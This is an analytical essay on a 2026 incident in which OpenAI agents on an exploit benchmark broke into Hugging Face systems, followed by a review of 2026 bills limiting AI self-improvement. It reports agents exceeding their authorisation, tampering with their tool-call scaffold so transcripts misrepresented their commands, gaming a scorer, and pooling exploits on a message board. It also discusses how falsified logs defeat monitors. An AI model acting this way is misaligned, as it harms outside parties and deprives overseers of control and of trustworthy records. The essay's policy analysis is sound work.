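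But the agents were wrong about their situation. OpenAI had never implemented the second check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they had already worked out. If they had known this, they would still have cheated on a test, but they would have had much less reason to break into another company to do it.

The agents had a good deal of accurate self-knowledge. They tracked their remaining budget, recognised other agents with the same task, and judged whether their own chances were worth protecting. Some with little to lose risked ending their own runs to try experiments that the others could learn from. After a reset wiped part of its memory, one agent noticed messages it had written but did not remember sending. This self-knowledge probably helped the agents cooperate, although neither report includes a test of what they would have done without it.

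Many agents also knew that the attack was outside their assignment. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." This occasionally restrained them. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to private data. But the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did. Knowing that they were in a test did not make the agents behave well either, though it might have that effect on a model that wants to look safe. They were trying to satisfy an automated scorer and seldom thought about hiding from people.

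### Whether any agent changed itself

Neither report mentions whether any agent changed its own weights or tried to. This doesn't prove that none did, especially since Wijk and colleagues covered only part of the episode. But a successful change would have been a major finding, and it would be odd for both reports to omit it.

The answer is less clear for the scaffold. In at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, agents interfered with the program that carried out their own tool calls. This altered the results, and later versions of the interference could make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. The program is part of the scaffold, so this was a small self-modification, although the investigators do not call it that. They saw only small, obvious trials but could not rule out subtler ones.

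The tampering was meant to deceive the scorer, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine's missing markers defeated a check. Neither report suggests that the break-in depended on the tampering. The reports seem to disagree about how far it reached. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. They may be describing different logs. This matters because a monitor that reads a falsified transcript could approve an action that never happened.

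The agents also changed one another's behaviour through the message board, where they shared tools, corrected mistakes and assigned work. The investigators believe that the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. Their influence on one another raises the same problem for a rule against self-modification as the three agents that edit one another's programs.

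Through training, the agents' conduct also influenced the weights of later versions, though more slowly and with OpenAI's training software making the changes. OpenAI found that the research model had sometimes been rewarded during training for breaking out of its limits. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent took full control of the machine, changed the time and earned the reward. These rewards make similar behaviour more likely, and the rate of such unauthorised probing rose in one of the training runs behind the model. A rule denying AI systems write access to their weights would not have prevented this influence.

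### Other explanations

The sandbox is the most obvious alternative. If the agents had been unable to reach the internet, they could not have attacked Hugging Face, whatever they knew about themselves. OpenAI had blocked direct internet access, but it let thousands of agents share a service with undiscovered weaknesses. Agents elsewhere have found similar openings. Wijk and colleagues note that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents.

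Impossible tasks seem to have supplied much of the motive. No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Comparing the two groups task by task gives

**(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47**

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Some of this may be because agents with hard tasks worked for longer and had more time to find the board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join when it allowed them more reasoning. Persistence is useful in a software engineer's assistant, but here it meant that agents kept looking for a way around a task they should have abandoned.

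Before the reports came out, The Decoder reported that METR had called for investigators to ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour. METR's own investigation did not cover that question. OpenAI's answer is plausible, and more credible because it is unflattering to the company, but neither report includes confirmation from anyone outside OpenAI.

The closest thing to an experiment on the missing safeguards is a test OpenAI built after the incident to measure how often a model compromises outside systems during ExploitGym. In preliminary results, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and surrounding program that OpenAI uses in its products. This improvement did not require removing the model's self-knowledge. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day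 before the break-in. These are OpenAI's claims about its own safeguards, so they need independent checks.

Even if safeguards made agents a hundred times less likely to attack another company, that might not be enough when agents can share what they find. If 500 of 10,000 agents would attack without the safeguards, 5 still would with them. In July, a single agent found the credentials and hundreds of others joined in.

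### How far one case can settle the question

The attack shows that AI agents can do serious harm without changing their weights, and apparently without any important change to their scaffolds. This refutes the claim that a system is safe because it cannot modify itself. One incident is not enough to test the more careful claim that such a system is far less dangerous than one that can modify itself.

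The Hugging Face attack is compatible with self-modification adding a lot of danger or very little. Suppose agents without self-modification cause a serious incident in 1 of every 1,000 large tests. Restricting self-modification would prevent nearly all the danger if self-modifying agents caused 50 incidents per 1,000 tests, but it would hardly help if they caused 1.2.

Counting incidents would not settle the matter either, because so few systems can modify themselves. If 10,000 systems with frozen weights each had a 0.1% chance of causing an incident in a year, and 10 self-modifying systems each had a 5% chance, the frozen systems would cause about 10 incidents a year and the self-modifying ones about one every two years. The frozen systems would have the higher total even though each self-modifying system was 50 times as likely to cause an incident.

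Self-modification might have made this attack worse. Many agents stopped suddenly early on July 12. If they had been able to write what they had learned into their weights, later agents could have started with that knowledge. But agents could already pass on some of it through shared notes. On July 19, agents running on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to the shared service.

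The case for blaming self-awareness has the same gap. The agents knew something about their situation, but so do many agents that never attack anyone, and the investigators had no otherwise identical agents without this knowledge to compare them with. There is better evidence that poor isolation was a cause, because the poor isolation gave the agents a route to Hugging Face that they would not otherwise have had.

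The incident does expose a practical weakness in relying on a ban on self-modification. OpenAI had not given the agents permission to enter Hugging Face, take over its internal service or tamper with their own tool calls, but they gained the ability anyway. Neither report says that they could have reached their own weights, but an agent skilled at hacking might eventually gain write access that its developers meant to withhold. Whether a model is unable to modify itself then depends on the security around it, which developers would have to test against the model's own hacking skills.

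## What bills and official proposals of 2026 would restrict

In September 2026, after several companies' models had broken through their developers' safeguards, members of the United States Congress began to propose outright bans. Most of the proposals since then have targeted self-improvement. According to Noahpinion's *should we pace ai self improvement*, the biggest question in the debate about slowing AI is whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI. None of the main American proposals targets self-awareness, so none matches Ackerman's red line.

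| Proposal | What it would restrict | When the limit applies | What lifts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Control Over AI Act, planned by Representative Ro Khanna | Recursive self-improvement, and a model's changes to its own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls | Once the law takes effect | Federal safeguards and an agency's approval |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, permanent ban | AI that outperforms people in most fields or could disempower humanity | During development and deployment | Nothing |
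| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, temporary pause | Training, modifying or fine-tuning large models, and deploying unreleased ones | Once the law takes effect | A fully staffed federal department with safety rules in place |
| Law proposed by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | Using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones | For 60 to 90 days | The end of the wait, unless an agency extends it |
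| Anthropic's own rule | The same use, except for safety work | For 14 days after training | The end of the wait |
| Demand by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank | Companies' use of recursive self-improvement | Immediately | Research that makes it safe |

Only Anthropic's rule is in force, and it binds only Anthropic.

### Khanna's ban on self-improving models

Khanna, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, called for a ban in mid-September. He was replying to an essay by Amodei that asked the industry to slow down. Khanna said Amodei had not gone "nearly far enough", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026).

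By the end of the month Khanna had a summary of a bill, which he gave to CNBC. Stan (2026), in *Civilizational extinction risk*, described the bill for The Next Web without having seen it. Khanna does not appear to have introduced the bill since, so its wording could still change.

The summary has two separate prohibitions, one on models that recursively improve themselves and one on models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The second is close to a rule that protects only named parts of a system. Under it, a robot could still revise its model of its own arm, and an assistant could still save notes, but neither could edit the program that switches it off.

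How much the first prohibition would cover depends on what "recursive self-improvement" means. Khanna describes it as AI that trains itself without needing people. He told NBC that nobody can build this yet and that governments should act before anyone can, according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*. Under this definition, the ban would stop nothing that companies do today. But Amodei used the same phrase in his September essay, quoted in Singh's (2026) *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, for something that "is starting to happen across the industry", because models already help people build the next generation. If the new agency adopted that definition, the ban would halt a good deal of current work.

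Even the narrower meaning leaves a loophole. Suppose a company's models design the experiments, write the code and train their successor, while a manager approves the whole programme once a week. A lawyer could argue that the system still depends on a person. Unless the bill specifies how much people must decide, a very small human role might make almost any process legal.

The phrase "core objectives" raises a different problem, because inspectors cannot read a model's learned goals from its weights and so could not easily tell whether those goals had changed. They can, however, check whether a model has permission to edit its shutdown program. If Ward is right that a model might change its goals by reflecting on them, such a change could break the law without leaving any record of an edit.

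The July attack on Hugging Face is a test case for the second prohibition. OpenAI's agents took control of a service meant to help isolate them, which looks like a change to their own containment. But a law can only punish people and companies. Under Khanna's plan, employees would face criminal penalties if they disabled safeguards or knowingly deployed an unauthorised system. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have let the agents out on purpose, but the company had deliberately switched off some safeguards for the test it was running. A version of the rule without exceptions might make that a crime.

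Other parts of the plan would probably have done more to prevent the attack. A new federal agency would set standards for sandboxes, kill switches and air gaps (physical separation of a computer from outside networks). It would also license the training and deployment of frontier models and receive reports from independent auditors inside each company. Khanna says he based the plan on talks with safety nonprofits, including METR, and not on requests from AI executives.

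The AI Kill Switch Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced on July 23, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The bill doesn't directly restrict self-awareness or self-modification, but a developer could hardly claim to have a working switch if the model could rewrite it.

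### A pause based on computing power

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) on September 23, and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the House (H.R. 10538) the next day. Both bills went to committees, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

The permanent ban covers AI that surpasses people in most fields and AI that could destroy or disempower humanity. A system that capable would be illegal even if it had no self-knowledge and could not change itself, and the ban would not cover a weak program just because it rewrote itself.

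*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, uses a wider, apparently earlier definition. It includes systems that match people across a broad range of tasks and systems that someone could "easily" modify to do so. The definition in the sponsors' announcement, which Orlando Advocate reprinted in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only AI that exceeds people in most domains and does not mention modification.

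That omission could matter for agents that edit their own scaffolds, since a better scaffold can make the same model far more capable. A test of a model's current abilities might miss what it could do after a few edits to its scaffold, and the wider definition would have taken this into account.

The temporary pause uses a much more measurable standard. Under the House bill, an advanced AI system is generally one whose training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the head of the new department would adjust this threshold every year. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations as

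**6 × number of weights × number of tokens in the training text**

where a token is a word or part of a word. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ and is covered. An earlier testing bill from 2025, S. 2938, which the U.S. Congress publishes on its website, defines an advanced system by a threshold ten times as high.

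During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not already on the market. This would stop a large model from retraining itself, but only as part of a ban on all retraining. If a released chatbot began giving dangerous medical advice, its developer might not be allowed to fine-tune it to correct the problem. The pause would hardly affect the robots that learn their own shape, since their networks are tiny by comparison.

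The sponsors intend the bill to address self-improvement. Casar said it would immediately halt AI's capacity "to develop new AI instead of humans", and Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he described recursive self-improvement as a target. The bill would also restrict systems that could help to create superintelligence. It therefore addresses AI systems building their successors, which a ban on write access would not prevent.

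The pause would end once the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. If Congress created the department but did not fund enough hiring, the pause could last for years without anyone deciding to extend it. The ban on superintelligence includes no such condition for ending. A person who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

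Some employees of leading AI companies support the bill. One, an OpenAI safety researcher, said superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). But the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. If neither house acts before this Congress ends in January 2027, the bills will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

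President Trump is also opposed. He told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in". His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release, roughly the requirement that both Khanna and Sanders want.

### A waiting period between models

On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement without prohibiting it. The law would also include risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside companies, and rules that pace progress in general. Amodei rejects a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely.

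The speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a developer could not use a new frontier model to make future models more capable. A qualified agency could extend it. Amodei wants people to have time to study each model before it helps build the next. He considers full recursive self-improvement, with no human involvement, ill-advised for any company. He thinks today's models cannot do it but may be able to soon.

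Anthropic has adopted a version of the rule with a shorter wait. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at developing later models, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* in The Business Times. Research on safety, security and alignment is exempt. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* in The Straits Times reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time.

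Both rules apply only to using a model to help build its successor. They don't limit what a model can know about itself or require anyone to lock its code. Khanna's ban would continue until an agency was satisfied, but under these rules a developer could proceed after 90 days unless the agency stepped in, even if it had learned nothing reassuring about its model.

A waiting period slows progress by less than its length, because researchers can carry on with the old model in the meantime. They lose only the extra speed that the new model would have given them. If the new model makes research s times as fast as the old one did, and the wait lasts W days, the delay is

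**W × (1 − 1/s)**

as long as the project would have outlasted the wait anyway with the old model. Suppose the next model needs 180 days of work at the old pace, and the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast. Without a wait, the work takes 120 days. With a 90-day wait, the first 90 days go at the old pace and the other half of the work takes 60 days, for a total of 150. The delay is 30 days. Anthropic's 14-day rule would delay the same project by less than five.

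The rule becomes stricter as self-improvement speeds up. If the new model made research ten times as fast, a 90-day wait would set research back 81 days. If models could build their successors overnight, a 90-day wait would allow only about four rounds a year in which each new model helped to build the next, while a 14-day wait would allow 26. The longer wait would therefore slow a runaway process considerably, but gradual acceleration only a little. Gradual acceleration may already have begun, since METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, largely thanks to AI.

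Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and held back the general release of new frontier models. Amodei says that no safety incident prompted the training delay and that the company will extend it if the safety work is not good enough by January. The delay gives Anthropic's engineers more time to secure the model, but it isn't a rule about self-improvement.

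OpenAI published its own statement the same day, saying it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it and asking other companies to make the same commitment. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by a software developer, the statement includes no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body.

### International statements

In September several heads of state issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Brakel (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute in *We must pressure AI companies*. He welcomed the call as the first time heads of state had recognised that companies cannot manage the risks of AI alone. But he wanted governments to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe, as the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had urged. Brakel also warned against shielding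 companies from liability.

His condition for lifting the limit is the strictest in the table apart from the permanent ban, because nobody knows how long the research will take or who would decide that it had succeeded. It is also the closest to a precautionary principle, because regulators could hold companies back until there was evidence of safety, without first needing evidence of harm.

The idea predates the present debate. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing agreed on red lines for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This red line also covers an AI system creating new systems of similar or greater ability. However, it would permit all work on such successors in which people still take part, and "help" is as hard to define as Khanna's human training.

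Khanna wants the United States and China to ban recursive self-improvement by treaty, with monitoring of the leading laboratories. He argues that China's government, because it runs a more closed society, has even more to fear from AI that escapes control. The two countries have agreed to begin a dialogue on AI risks, but they have not agreed to inspect each other's companies.

### Where self-awareness does appear

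Most of these proposals don't mention self-awareness, but China's AI Safety Governance Framework does. The first version, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, lists AI becoming self-aware, copying itself and seeking power among the ways people might lose control of it. But the framework is guidance on managing risks and does not prohibit self-aware systems.

Utah passed a law in 2024 that prevents its public authorities from recognising AI as a legal person, and an Ohio bill would declare AI systems nonsentient. Both measures limit an AI system's legal status, but neither would stop a developer from building a system with detailed knowledge of itself.

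### What inspectors could check

Lawmakers probably have a practical reason to prefer limits on self-improvement to limits on self-awareness, even if few of them have compared the two. Self-improvement uses computers, files and permissions, which leave records, while self-awareness has to be inferred from tests that give conflicting results.

Suppose a company finishes training a model on March 1 and the law requires a 60-day wait. An inspector could ask for a list of every job the model ran before April 30 and which team ordered it. If the team building the next model used it on March 20, the company would have to explain why.

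An inspector can also check an agent's permissions by logging in to its account and trying to change its shutdown program. Large training runs need so much computing power that a company would struggle to hide them from its chip and electricity suppliers. Brakel wants governments to invest in hardware that could verify compliance with a future agreement between the United States and China.

But records are useful only if neither the inspected company nor its AI can alter them. AI agents altered their records in both the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments and the Hugging Face attack. Inspectors would therefore need copies of the logs on computers that the model, and ideally the company, cannot access.

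Small improvements are harder to detect than large ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains came from edits to a scaffold, which took little computation and didn't involve training any model. Neither a threshold of 10²⁵ operations nor a meter on a data centre's electricity would detect this kind of improvement.

A company could also comply with a waiting period in form only. It might have the new model write 100,000 worked solutions to programming problems for a safety study, train the old model on them, and then assign the old model to work on the successor. The old model would bring some of the new model's ability to the project, even though the new model never worked on it directly. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover the new model's output as well as the model itself.

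The exemption for safety work raises a similar problem. Training a coding agent to admit when its tests have failed makes it more honest and also better at writing software. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research, and that no outsider has to check its 14 days or publish a log of them. The post adds that Amodei's essay suggests an evaluator could judge what counts as safety work.

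Independent evaluators would help only if they had enough access. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised them the same access as employees. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says the companies have not fully kept this promise, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. He also worries that a company could satisfy a legal requirement for risk assessments with a report that was written for that purpose and differed from its real assessment.

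### Critics who want stronger limits

Andrew Yoon, head of research at the safety nonprofit CivAI, thinks Amodei's waiting periods are too short. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that nothing in the proposal would stop AI progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today". The arithmetic above largely supports him, because a delay of 20 to 30 days for each model would not offset much of a speed-up in a project that takes months.

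Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, object to approving models one at a time. They argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so companies would carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". This objection also applies to Khanna's bill, because an agency's approval would lift his ban. It has less force against the permanent ban on superintelligence, though regulators would still have to judge whether a system was capable enough to be illegal.

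Other critics doubt that Anthropic means it. In October the company had promoted a draft federal bill under which only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden some state rules. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, liked much of the November essay but said the company's lobbying had been "consistent with" wanting to race towards self-improvement with little oversight. Amodei now says that federal law should leave states largely free to go further. His sincerity matters for predicting what Congress will pass, but it would not affect how well the waiting period works.

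### Critics who think limits would do harm

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, warned in September that rushing into new rules could stifle American innovation and lose "the race to China". Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States released three generations of frontier models a year and each lost 20 to 30 days, it would fall behind its previous schedule by 60 to 90 days a year. A six-month lead would then last two or three years if Chinese developers kept their present pace and nothing else changed. That is a substantial loss, but it would leave time to negotiate, whereas an open-ended pause would use up the same lead in six months.

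The argument that restrictions would make companies fall behind their competitors is weaker against a ban on models editing their own shutdown controls, because it is hard to see how such a ban would slow a company down.

Another objection concerns who would hold the power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, says Amodei worries about aligning AI but ignores the officials who could block it. Le Pogam also fears that established companies, which can afford large legal teams, would write rules that keep newcomers out. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports these criticisms at length and with clear sympathy.

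Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a small firm that adapts an existing model would avoid most of the cost. But a firm trying to reach the frontier would face the same tests, evaluators and waiting periods as Anthropic, with far less money. Legislators could reduce this problem by paying for the evaluators with public funds or by charging companies according to their revenue. A company needs no legal team to observe the waiting period, and the delay would hurt a newcomer less than it hurt the leader, because a newcomer can keep using other companies' older models while it waits.
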